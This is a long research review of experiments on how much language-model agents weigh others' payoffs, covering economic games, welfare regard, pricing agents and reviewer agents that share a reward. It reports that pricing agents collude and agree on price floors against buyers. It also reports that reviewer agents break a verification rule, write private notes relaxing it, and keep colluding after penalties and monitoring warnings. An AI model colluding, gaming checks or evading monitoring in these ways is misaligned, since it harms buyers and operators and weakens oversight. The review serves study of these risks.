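In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave models a social value orientation and observed how they played. In their centipede game, two players take turns either taking three quarters of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passing. If both always pass, they get nothing in one version and an even split in the other.

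A player who expects the other to take at the next turn needs a certain λ to pass:

| Turn | Payoffs from taking (self, other) | Payoffs if the other takes next (self, other) | λ needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 10 | 20, 60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60, 20 | 30, 90 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 90, 30 | 40, 120 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 120, 40 | 50, 150 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 150, 50 | 60, 180 | 0.69 |

However, passing doesn't prove that a player cares about the other's payoff. A selfish player might pass at turn 1 because it expects the other to pass too, which would let it take 90 at turn 3.

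Saponara and colleagues tested eight models with their reasoning modes switched off. By default, the models differed widely. In the version that ended with an even split, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took the pot from the third turn on. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) likewise reports that cooperation varies across providers and generations, so an estimate for one model may not apply to its successor.

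The researchers then showed each model a real person's six slider choices, score and type, and told it to act accordingly. Models given more prosocial profiles generally passed more often, except on the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where prosocial profiles made taking slightly more likely. Concern for the other player favors taking there, because taking gives the other player 60 and passing gives both players zero.

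Using the mix of profiles found among the human players also brought the models' choices closer to human ones. The average error fell by 36 per cent in the version with an even split and by 25 per cent in the version that ends with nothing. The remaining error was often large, and in the version that ends with nothing, all but two of the models were further from human behaviour than a coin flip at every turn.

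When Saponara and colleagues gave the models the slider test without a profile, the scores depended on how they presented it. GPT-5.4 looked selfish when asked to choose as a participant and prosocial when asked to predict what a participant would choose. Reversing the order of the options also changed the scores. On average, these scores had no detectable relationship with how the models played the centipede game. A model can evidently act on an assigned weight for others' payoffs without having a stable weight of its own.

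### Separating what an agent wants from whom it cares about

All of these tests give the agent the exact payoffs of each option. In ordinary work, an observer sees only what agents do, and the same behaviour can have different explanations. Suppose a kitchen robot keeps handing ingredients to another robot. Its own reward might include a point for each ingredient it hands over, or it might earn nothing from this but have a positive λ, with the other robot gaining from each ingredient.

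Changing a robot's partner can help show whether it hands over ingredients for its own reward or for its partner's. If it keeps handing them to a partner that has no use for them, the reward is probably its own, but if it stops, it was probably acting for its partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis use this idea to show that watching each agent in two sufficiently different groups identifies both its rewards and λ, the weight it gives to others' payoffs.

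The method first estimates each agent's policy from recordings of its actions. It then searches for combinations of rewards and weights under which each policy would be a best response to the others, or close to one. The agents therefore don't have to be perfectly rational.

In random simulated games with three players, the error in the estimated weights was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with data from only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In a simulated kitchen, the method inferred each chef's rewards from the behavior of chefs that were selfish or slightly spiteful. Partners built from these estimates, with any λ from −8 to 8, behaved almost the same as partners built from the chefs' true rewards.

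Villin and Dimitrakakis tested only simulated agents. They assume, among other things, that an agent has the same λ whoever it interacts with, which may not be true of language models.

### Help between agents at work

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed models in realistic jobs and varied the agent they dealt with. They use "welfare regard" for a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another possible subject of welfare, for its own sake. The five models they tested were Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. (All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which makes Claude.)

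Their four main settings, out of seven, were:

- A manager model sees a reviewer insult the subagent that is writing code for it, and can comfort the subagent or report the reviewer.
- A model has filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and can give up places to a coworker that would otherwise get nothing done.
- A model sees a peer on a message board struggling with a mathematical proof, and can offer comfort or practical help.
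- A user asks a model to build an experiment that might be bad for the model it studies, and the model can object or add protections.

Across all seven settings, Claude showed apparent regard an average of 38 per cent of the time, and the others 27 to 32 per cent. That average combines acts that require very different sacrifices. A model gives up almost nothing by writing a kind sentence, so the act is compatible with a λ barely above zero. Giving up a place in the queue delays the model's own work, and therefore its operator's, so it is better evidence that the model gives weight to other agents' payoffs.

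Models that were generous with comfort were often not generous with material help, and vice versa. Claude leaned towards comfort and GPT towards material help. Grok almost never comforted anyone but was the most willing to give up places in the queue. In the manager's role, most models offered some comfort, but none reported the abusive reviewer in more than 10 per cent of trials.

Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an insulted subagent 43 per cent of the time but supported a struggling peer only 14 per cent of the time. Kimi behaved about the same in both situations. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may feel responsible for its subagent. However, the situations differ in more than the role, since the subagent had suffered abuse and the peer merely had a hard task.

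Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own family, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. In a test where agents needed shared resources, the researchers swapped the models' names and found that the name had a clear effect but the underlying model had no significant effect. Claude gave resources 51 per cent of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, and 15 per cent of the time to Claude Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5.

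Claude seldom gave the partner's name as its reason. It usually said that it shared with a supposed Claude because sharing was efficient, and that it refused a supposed GPT because it needed to focus on its own task. An operator therefore can't find out how much weight an agent puts on others' payoffs by asking it to justify its decisions. The name effect also contradicts the assumption that an agent has a single $\lambda$, although an observer could still estimate a separate $\lambda_{ij}$ for each type of partner.

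Other results look more like what a weight on payoffs would produce. Claude acted as a monitor that could step into a hostile conversation between two agents, but doing so left other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three others would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. This covers three of the six conversations tested, because the number left unreviewed made no difference in the rest. In another test, Claude had to choose between its own task and a peer's. It kept to its own when the peer showed moderate distress or none, but nearly always helped when the distress was high.

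Neither result gives a value for λ. When Claude stepped in, other conversations lost a review, so it was weighing some agents' payoffs against others' rather than against its own. The distressed peer never stated what help was worth to it.

### Instructions, favours and manners

Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that concern for the recipient caused any of these acts. A model might help because of how the request was phrased. For example, the models added more protections to an experiment when the user called it AI welfare research than when the user called it safety research or gave no reason. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that slight changes to a prompt can significantly change how much a model gives in a dictator game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates this effect with pairs of prompts that differ in a single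 word, "generous" or "selfish". An estimate of λ should therefore come from many wordings, and the spread between them is as informative as the average.

A helpful model may also expect something in return. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma switched to defection after its partner defected. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent with λ = 1 would have kept cooperating, because cooperating with a defector requires a λ of only ¼. Dictator games remove this motive because the recipient can't repay the model, but a coworker in a computing queue might be able to.

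Language models learn from text in which people comfort upset colleagues and divide money evenly, and they may reproduce these social habits without weighing any payoffs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models with a reasoning mode gave away more in a dictator game after the researchers induced sadness, much as people do, although the sums at stake were the same. The sums were also hypothetical, so neither the models nor their operators lost anything by giving money away.

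The cause of an agent's considerate behavior matters much more for predicting what it will do in a different job than in one like the job tested. A model that comforts a peer out of politeness might still undercut a competitor, while one that gives weight to the competitor's payoff might not.

None of these studies measured regard for a rival seller, and none included buyers. A struggling subagent is on the same side as its manager, and helping it usually harms nobody. In a two-player game, the partner is the only other player, so a λ of 1 could mean concern for everyone or only for the partner. In the earlier quantity market, concern for everyone lowers the price, while concern only for the rival raises it. The models in Abels and colleagues' study had a λ near 1 in questionnaires and near 0 in games, so the results don't show even how they would treat a rival.

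## Experiments with language-model sellers: own profit, moral preferences and instructions

Firms have started to use language models to set prices, so how a model treats a rival seller matters to buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small shop where Anthropic let its model Claude choose the prices, and Delta Airlines' announcement that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares.

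In most experiments with language-model sellers, each seller's instructions are to maximise its own profit, which implies no weight on the other seller's profit (λ = 0). Prices still often end up well above the competitive level. The cause could be patience, poor arithmetic or some leftover concern for the other seller, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the price alone.

### A standard market

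Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer set the pattern for this research in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their design and repeats it with a different model. Two agents sell slightly different products for 300 rounds. Each round, both choose a price, then see both prices and their own sales and profit. They never see the demand formula and can't send messages. A language model has no memory between rounds, so each prompt includes the results of the last 100 rounds and the agent's own notes on plans and insights from the previous round.

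Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 after testing several models as monopolists. Experiments with a model that can't find a good price when it has no competitor are unlikely to show much about competition.

Each unit costs 1 to make, and seller *i* sells

$$q_i = \frac{100\,e^{8-4p_i}}{1 + e^{8-4p_1} + e^{8-4p_2}}$$

where the 1 in the denominator accounts for customers who buy nothing. If the sellers meet only once and each puts weight λ on the other's profit, the equilibrium price is

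$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-(1+\lambda)s}$$

where *s* is the fraction of potential customers that each seller serves at that price. This gives the following benchmarks for the experiments:

| Outcome | Price | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equals cost | 1.00 | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |
| One-off competition, λ = 0 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| One-off competition, λ = ½ | 1.71 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 111.3 |
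| Joint monopoly, or λ = 1 | 1.93 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

Two sellers that charge 1.71 might therefore be selfish and partly colluding, or each might care half as much about the other's profit as about its own.

### Sellers told only to make money

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts made the user's long-run profit the top priority. The cautious prompt added that the agent should not undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales volume. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or coordination.

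Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the cautious prompt and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Agents given that prompt already understood that lower prices sell more, so the reminder in the other prompt seems to have changed what agents paid attention to rather than what they knew.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes and found frequent concerns about price wars, especially with the cautious prompt. They then rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing such a concern, and restarted from that point. Prices were significantly higher as a result. This is fairly good evidence that fear of retaliation kept prices high, as one would expect of a selfish, patient seller.

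The retaliation was mild. With the cautious prompt, an agent whose rival cut its price by 10 cents lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next round. If the rival's cut was permanent, the estimates imply a total response of about 2 cents, a fifth of the cut. A very patient selfish seller that expects its rival to match a fifth of every price change should behave as if λ = 0.2, by the reasoning that linked beliefs and concern in quantity markets. It would charge about 1.56, well below the near-monopoly prices in many runs. The agents may have kept prices higher because they expected a much harsher response to a large cut, which a regression on small price changes can't measure, or because they hadn't discovered that undercutting would be profitable.

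In Garra's reproduction with DeepSeek-V3.1, the cautious prompt again led to higher prices, but only about 5 per cent of those runs exceeded the monopoly price, and with the undercutting prompt the average price was below the competitive one. Yet these sellers responded to each other much more strongly than the GPT-4 sellers did. The estimates imply that they would eventually match about 95 per cent of a permanent price cut, though this figure is rough because it depends heavily on how sticky each seller's own price was. If the threat of retaliation fully explained the high prices, the DeepSeek sellers should have charged more than the GPT-4 sellers, but they charged less.

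The high prices don't depend on the sellers' starting prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports 20 runs with a small DeepSeek reasoning model, in which the price history began within 5 cents of the competitive price. The sellers charged an average of 1.67 over 300 rounds, with a profit gain of 0.44 on the scale from competition to joint monopoly. Unlike the GPT-4 sellers, they had no notes from earlier rounds.

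A high price can also be a mistake. In the same paper, sellers given the task as a symbolic maths problem, without words such as "price" and "profit", charged 2.83 and earned less than they would have under competition. High prices hurt buyers either way, but it is only useful to call them collusion when the sellers profit from them.

### Sellers that can talk to each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once and had agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each would cover.

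After Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but matching is weaker evidence of it than an agreed price floor, because competitive sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price. The level of the matched price would show whether the agents were colluding.

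Anthropic suggests that agents collude easily because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their project the same name. In Douglas and colleagues' study, identical deterministic algorithms colluded for a similar reason. But similarity doesn't always favour cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

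### Patience, information and unlike rivals

Real competitors differ in their software, their data and how soon they need a profit. Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives such differences. They used a mid-sized DeepSeek reasoning model in the same kind of market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each pairing. The prompt gave sellers a discount factor of 0.95 if they were meant to be patient and 0 if they were meant to care only about the current round. In a check before the main experiment, the model was alone in the market and came within 1 per cent of the monopoly price by trial and error.

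| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without data on its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient language model and fixed Q-learning seller | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient language model and Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
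| Two patient, one larger model and one smaller | 1.78 | 21% |

Because most of the competitive price is cost, a 22 per cent increase in price raises the markup by about 70 per cent, from 0.47 to 0.80. At a price of 1.80, the two sellers together earn about 21 more than under competition in the standard market, and buyers lose about 29.

The seller without data on its rival's prices couldn't tell whether its rival was undercutting it. In one run it kept its price at 1.60. Its better-informed rival tested whether the first seller would follow a higher price, then settled at 1.55. A selfish seller facing a steady price of 1.60 would earn the most by charging about 1.53, so the informed seller was taking nearly all the business it profitably could.

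Language models of different sizes colluded almost as well as identical ones, but took more than twice as long to reach a stable price. The larger model settled on a price early and the smaller one learned to follow it. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning seller, the Q-learning seller never followed the language model's price, and the pair never reached a stable high price.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. Prices averaged 2.00 with three sellers and 1.63 with four. With five, prices never stabilised and ended near 1.51. They describe the last two prices as 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, but their benchmark of 1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers. If the demand formula stayed the same as the market grew, five selfish sellers should charge about 1.31 in one-off competition. A price of 1.51 would then be about 15 per cent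 above the competitive level, so buyers would still pay considerably more because the agents held back from competing, even without stable collusion.

High prices were also less fragile with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. In five runs per pairing, two patient sellers charged 2.31. They charged 2.00 when one was short-sighted and 2.09 when one lacked data. Mixing the sellers lowered the price, as before, but it stayed above the monopoly price of 1.93. Because 2.31 is so far above the monopoly price, each seller earns only about 7 per cent more than under competition, while consumer surplus falls from 71.5 to about 11.

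### Sellers trained to be selfish or moral

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, changed the preferences of the model itself. They began with GPT-4o. In six versions of a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it cooperated as first mover 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people, and the size of the payoffs made little difference. When they fitted a model of preferences to its choices across three kinds of game, they estimated a strong aversion to earning more than its partner (guilt), roughly equivalent to a λ of 1.6 towards a partner who earns less.

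GPT-4o remained highly cooperative whether plain-language instructions told it to be self-interested or to balance self-interest with morality. Lu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it, continuing its training on examples of the behaviour they wanted. The newer models in Abels and colleagues' study responded much more strongly to such plain-language instructions.

They made one selfish version and one moral version, with 400 examples for each. Each example contained a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, all whole numbers between 0 and 100, and a worked calculation of the best strategy. The calculations assumed that the other player would cooperate about as often as people had in an earlier experiment: 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection. The selfish version's best strategy maximised the player's own expected payoff,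 while the moral version's maximised the *homo moralis* objective with κ = ½, which puts half the weight on what the player would earn if the other followed the same strategy. In most examples, Lu and colleagues chose payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism, would have led to a different strategy. None of the examples involved prices.

The training only partly worked. The selfish version never cooperated as second mover, which is correct for a selfish player, but it always cooperated as first mover, even though its stated beliefs implied that this was unprofitable. The moral version cooperated 98 per cent of the time as first mover and returned cooperation 89 per cent of the time. When Lu and colleagues refitted the preference model, they estimated κ at 0.41 for the moral version and 0.17 for the selfish one, whose training examples assumed a κ of zero.

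They then put the models in the standard market with Fish and colleagues' two prompts. Each pairing played three 300-round runs with each prompt, and the prices below are averages over the last 20 rounds. The numbers in brackets are the λ values that would produce the same prices in one-off competition.

| Sellers | Cautious prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary GPT-4o | 1.84 (λ = 0.77) | 1.53 (λ = 0.13) |
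| Two selfish | 1.73 (λ = 0.53) | 1.48 (λ = 0.01) |
| Two moral | 1.64 (λ = 0.36) | 1.44 (λ = −0.10) |
| Selfish seller facing a moral one | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Moral seller facing a selfish one | 1.68 | 1.49 |

Moral sellers charged the least with both prompts, and with the undercutting prompt they charged less than selfish sellers should. Lu and colleagues consider this price below the competitive level consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. But the formula used in training implies prices above the competitive level. A seller that considers how much it would earn if its rival charged the same price should want both to charge the monopoly price, because the formula counts the seller's own profit but not what buyers lose. In one-off competition in this market, two sellers with κ = ½ should charge 1.71, the same as two altruists with λ = ½. The moral sellers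 charged less than that with both prompts.

Something other than the objective in the training data must therefore have caused the low prices. The model may have learned a general idea of moral conduct that includes not overcharging customers, or the training may have made it respond differently to prompts. With three runs per pairing, chance could also explain some of the difference. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on 400 equally long examples unrelated to morality or self-interest.

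It would also be a mistake to infer a seller's weight λ from its prices. GPT-4o's apparent λ, shown in brackets, falls from 0.77 to 0.13 between the two columns, although nobody changed its preferences. Changing the prompt moved sellers' average prices by 0.17 to 0.31, while replacing two ordinary sellers with two moral ones moved them by 0.09 to 0.20.

When a moral seller met a selfish one, the moral seller charged slightly more with both prompts. At the average prices for the cautious prompt, the selfish seller would earn about 30.5 per round and the moral seller 28.5. This pattern could arise because only the moral seller gives weight to its rival's profit, or because the moral seller rarely changes its price. Lu and colleagues observed that the moral seller often settled on a price and hardly changed it, which allowed the selfish seller to keep its price high and earn more.

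### Telling sellers not to collude

An operator that wants its agent to compete might tell it not to collude. Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini this instruction without explaining how to follow it. In three of the four pairings, prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05, just above cost. In the fourth, where one seller lacked data on its rival's prices, they fell to 1.44.

A seller that refuses to collude should charge 1.47. At 1.04, each operator earns about a tenth of its competitive profit and would lose money if it had substantial fixed costs. The instruction may not have caused such low prices, since two short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05 without it. This model may tend to price close to cost whenever it is not trying to keep prices up.

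In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, instructing the small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and reduced the profit gain from 0.44 to 0.19. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the price to 2.07. The paper attributes the higher prices and lower profits to the extra text making the model less rational. The same instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so the failure probably has more to do with the small model than with the instruction.

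When sellers using the small model were given such an instruction, their profits fell towards the competitive level, but only because prices rose so high that customers left. Someone looking only at profits would have wrongly concluded that the instruction worked.

Warnings about monitoring had a weaker effect. Garra's experiment had seven runs for each prompt. With the cautious prompt, a warning that the market was monitored reduced the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price rose slightly, from 1.40 to 1.45. The small DeepSeek model charged 1.62 when told that its behaviour would be monitored, and 1.57 when told that its thoughts would be monitored too.

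Garra got a larger price reduction by changing the sellers' profits. Each seller built up a liability when it charged more than the competitive price, and was shown its real profit minus the expected penalty. The sellers weren't told the rule, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had worked it out. With the cautious prompt, the price fell to 1.51. The penalty works somewhat like a weight on buyers' payoffs in the seller's objective, because the seller's reward falls as buyers pay more, but the penalty stops growing once prices return to the competitive level.

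Outside competition had an even larger effect. When Garra added a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47, the language models' prices fell to 1.33 with the cautious prompt and 1.29 with the undercutting prompt. Part of this drop is ordinary competition, since even selfish sellers should charge only about 1.38 in that market. The rest suggests that the two models had difficulty keeping prices high alongside a seller that did not respond to their prices.

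### Asking for low prices

None of these experiments gave a seller a stated weight on its rival's profit or on consumer surplus. The closest are some prompts in which the small DeepSeek model received a goal other than profit:

| Goal in the prompt | Average price | Units sold by each seller |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 43.5 |
| Minimise price | 1.32 | 48.2 |
| Minimise profit | 1.28 | 43.9 |
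| Maximise demand | 1.84 | 35.9 |

Sellers asked to maximise demand charged more and sold less than sellers asked to maximise profit. Those asked to minimise their price stopped well above cost. The paper suggests that the model tended to avoid lowering profit even when instructed to pursue a different aim. An operator can't assume that a prompt with a customer-friendly goal will make a model serve customers, at least if the model is this small.

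An explicit weight would give the operator something to check the prices against. Suppose each seller puts weight λ on its rival's profit and weight μ on consumer surplus. The one-off price in the standard market is then

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25\,(1-\mu)}{1-(1+\lambda)s}$$

If λ is ½, a μ of about 0.45 brings the price back to the selfish level of 1.47. By this measure, the sellers asked to minimise their price behaved as if λ were 0 and μ were about a third. At μ = 1 the price equals cost for any λ below 1. In the quantity market, equal concern for buyers pushed the price below cost when sellers ignored their rival's losses, but it doesn't do so here. When a seller raises its price by a penny, it gains a penny from each of its customers and each customer loses a penny, so at μ = 1 the gain and loss cancel out. The only other effect is on sales, and when the price equals cost, gaining or losing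 a sale doesn't change either seller's profit.

Outsiders are mostly unaffected when two people's agents trade with each other instead of selling as competitors. Suppose one person's agent is selling a bicycle that its owner values at 60 to the agent of a buyer who values it at 100. Any price in between divides a gain of 40 between them. If the seller's agent cares about the buyer, it may accept 70 when it could have got 85. That costs the owner 15 and saves the buyer 15, but no third party is worse off. The owner might still object to the agent's generosity, whereas in the pricing experiments both owners gain and the customers have reason to object.

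### Telling concern for a rival from long-run self-interest

A seller may keep its price high because it values its rival's profit, or because it fears what its rival will do next. The agents' written reasons don't show which motive is at work. Anthropic's agent wrote that a price war would burn "everyone's margin", which includes its own. The small DeepSeek model colluded more when a prompt that hinted at collusion also included a warning that its thoughts would be monitored, but another model that read its reasoning judged that reasoning no more collusive than without the warning.

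Experiments can separate the two motives by removing the future while leaving the rival's profit in place, or the other way round. In the standard market, a selfish seller that fears retaliation and a seller with λ = ½ that ignores the future should respond differently:

| Change to the market | Selfish but far-sighted seller | Seller with λ = ½ that ignores the future |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers know which round is the last | Charges 1.47 in that round | Still charges 1.71 |
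| The rival's price stays at 1.60 whatever happens | Charges 1.53 | Charges 1.66 |
| A new rival arrives each round, knowing nothing of the past | Charges 1.47 | Still charges 1.71 |
| The rival acts as before, but its profit goes to nobody | Doesn't change its price | Cuts its price, at first to about 1.58 |

The seller must be told about the change and treat it as true. A model that has avoided price wars for 300 rounds might simply continue the pattern in the last round, and would then look like an altruist. This problem is less likely when the experiment varies who receives the rival's profit, because the rival's behaviour stays the same. Varying the recipient would also help distinguish altruism from the morality that Lu and colleagues tried to instil. *Homo moralis* gives no weight to the other player's payoff, so it has no reason to cut its price when nobody receives that payoff.

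Keppo and colleagues' test of short-sighted sellers comes close to removing future profit as a motive. The sellers' average price was 1.472, with a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs, whereas a pair with λ = ½ would have charged 1.71. Even a price one standard deviation higher would imply a λ of only about 0.03. The same model charged 1.80 when its prompt made it patient, so long-run self-interest explains the higher price much better than concern for the rival does. The informed seller that undercut a rival with no data also showed little sign of such concern. However, the prompts in both cases asked for the seller's own profit. A model that shows no concern under that instruction might show a good deal if its operator asked it to be considerate.

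The test is less informative with GPT-5-mini. Its short-sighted sellers charged a price of 1.05, which the formula can explain only if λ is about −10, meaning that each seller would give up ten units of its own profit to reduce its rival's by one. The model far more likely wasn't maximising any such objective, in which case the formula can't measure its concern for anyone.

Small pricing errors can also look like moderate concern for a rival's profit. In one run that paired a patient seller with a short-sighted one, the short-sighted seller charged about 1.60, when its most profitable response to the rival's price of 1.65 was about 1.55. The difference is consistent with a λ of 0.2, but it reduced the seller's profit by only about 1 per cent, and a seller learning by trial and error could easily miss a gain that small. A convincing measurement would need many runs and a comparison with the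 same model when nobody receives the rival's profit.

The products also have to differ. In a one-off market with identical products, prices fall to cost for every λ below 1, as in the earlier theory, so an experimenter who sees this can conclude only that λ isn't 1. In a repeated market, a higher λ lets less patient sellers collude. But two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 can collude even if they are selfish, so an experimenter couldn't infer anything about λ from high prices there.

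## Experiments with agents that share a reward: cooperation at their operator's expense

In the pricing experiments, sellers' agents gained at customers' expense. Sometimes a single operator runs two agents that check each other's work, and the operator loses if the agents cooperate too readily.

### A joint bonus for approved work

Suppose two agents each write a report and then review the other's. The operator awards 10 points for every approved report. If the points go only to the author, agent 1's verdict on agent 2's report doesn't affect agent 1's reward, so agent 1 has no immediate reason to approve a bad report.

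Now suppose the operator wants to encourage teamwork and gives each agent the total. If the two reports earn $b_1$ and $b_2$ points, agent 1's objective becomes

$$u_1 = b_1 + b_2$$

This is the weighted objective with λ = 1, with the weight applied to the partner's points but not to the operator's earnings. Approving agent 2's report now adds 10 to agent 1's reward, even if the report is bad.

Suppose one report in five is faulty, and the operator earns 15 from each sound report it uses and loses 60 from each faulty one. If the agents reject every faulty report, each gets 16 points per round and the operator earns 24, on average. If they approve every report, each gets 20 points and the operator earns nothing on average.

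Any positive weight λ, however small, would do the same damage, because the reviewer loses nothing by approving a faulty report. Even if the reviewer itself lost 4 points for approving one, it would still do so when λ was above 0.4. Separate bonuses don't fully solve the problem, because selfish agents that meet repeatedly can trade approvals.

*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing teams of agents, checks whether some members coordinated on a hidden aim of their own and measures how much this harmed the team's performance on its original task. It looks for collusive actions, since agents may talk about colluding without doing it.

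### A rule that left only rejection

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied a less obvious case, in which agents earned rewards for correct verdicts rather than for approval. Two language-model agents worked together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solved its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code had a bug. The agents then exchanged messages and accepted or rejected each other's work.

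An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of its partner's work. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent's messages can carry only about 1,000 characters in total, so the complete log never arrives and the agent must reject.

Both agents receive the same reward, 10 points for each of the two verdicts that correctly reflects whether the work was right. They learn whether their verdicts were correct, write private notes, and remember all earlier episodes. Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept.

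According to Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, who used the same set-up, collusion occurred in 93.6 per cent of the original runs across ten models. Luo and colleagues also rescored the published runs for 10 of the 50 task sequences, which gives a comparison between models:

| Model | Episodes in which both accepted | Runs with at least one such episode | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
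| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 86.0% |

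If a partner's work is right with probability *p*, accepting it without the log earns an average of 10*p* points from that verdict, and rejecting it earns 10(1−*p*). When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B themselves, it solved 87 per cent of its tasks, so accepting its work earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting it 1.3. A more competent partner increases the incentive to break the rule, but competence doesn't explain much of the difference in how often models collude. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, solved slightly fewer tasks than Gemma but colluded six times as often.

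An agent rewarded only for its own verdict would still earn 8.7 by accepting and 1.3 by rejecting, because its verdict doesn't affect whether its partner's verdict in that episode is correct. The high rates of collusion are therefore good evidence that agents will break a rule when feedback rewards them for it, but they give little reason to think that the agents did so because they shared rewards. An experimenter could test the effect of sharing by rewarding each agent only for its own verdict and keeping everything else the same.

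The operator's loss is also less clear than in the example of the reports. In Luo and colleagues' run, 10.5 per cent of Qwen's verdicts accepted faulty work when the log couldn't be sent. But following the rule would have required Qwen to reject all the work, including the 87 per cent that was correct.

Luo and colleagues calculate how large a penalty would be needed to make rejection worthwhile. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an additional penalty *h* for accepting faulty work. Accepting without the log is better whenever

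$$h < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

which is about 11 at *p* = 0.87 and 36 at *p* = 0.95. If *h* is the operator's actual extra loss from a fault, an agent that cared fully about the operator would also accept without evidence unless faults were very expensive. An operator might still want the rule, for instance because it needs proof that somebody checked the work.

No agent accepted without the log in the first episode of Luo and colleagues' runs. Qwen learned to do so after feedback marked its rejections as wrong 91 per cent of the time. It usually responded to this feedback by writing a private note that relaxed the rule. It accepted in the next episode 72 per cent of the time after such a note, compared with 9 per cent without one. Shi and colleagues found that limiting how much history the agents could see reduced collusion.

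### Changing the reward, the partner and the memory

An operator that discovers collusion might remove the reward or replace one of the agents. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both responses in a shorter version of the game with only code-checking tasks. Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, saved their histories, and then resumed each history several times with a different change. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

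| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
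| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Past messages deleted, reward stops | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| All memory wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

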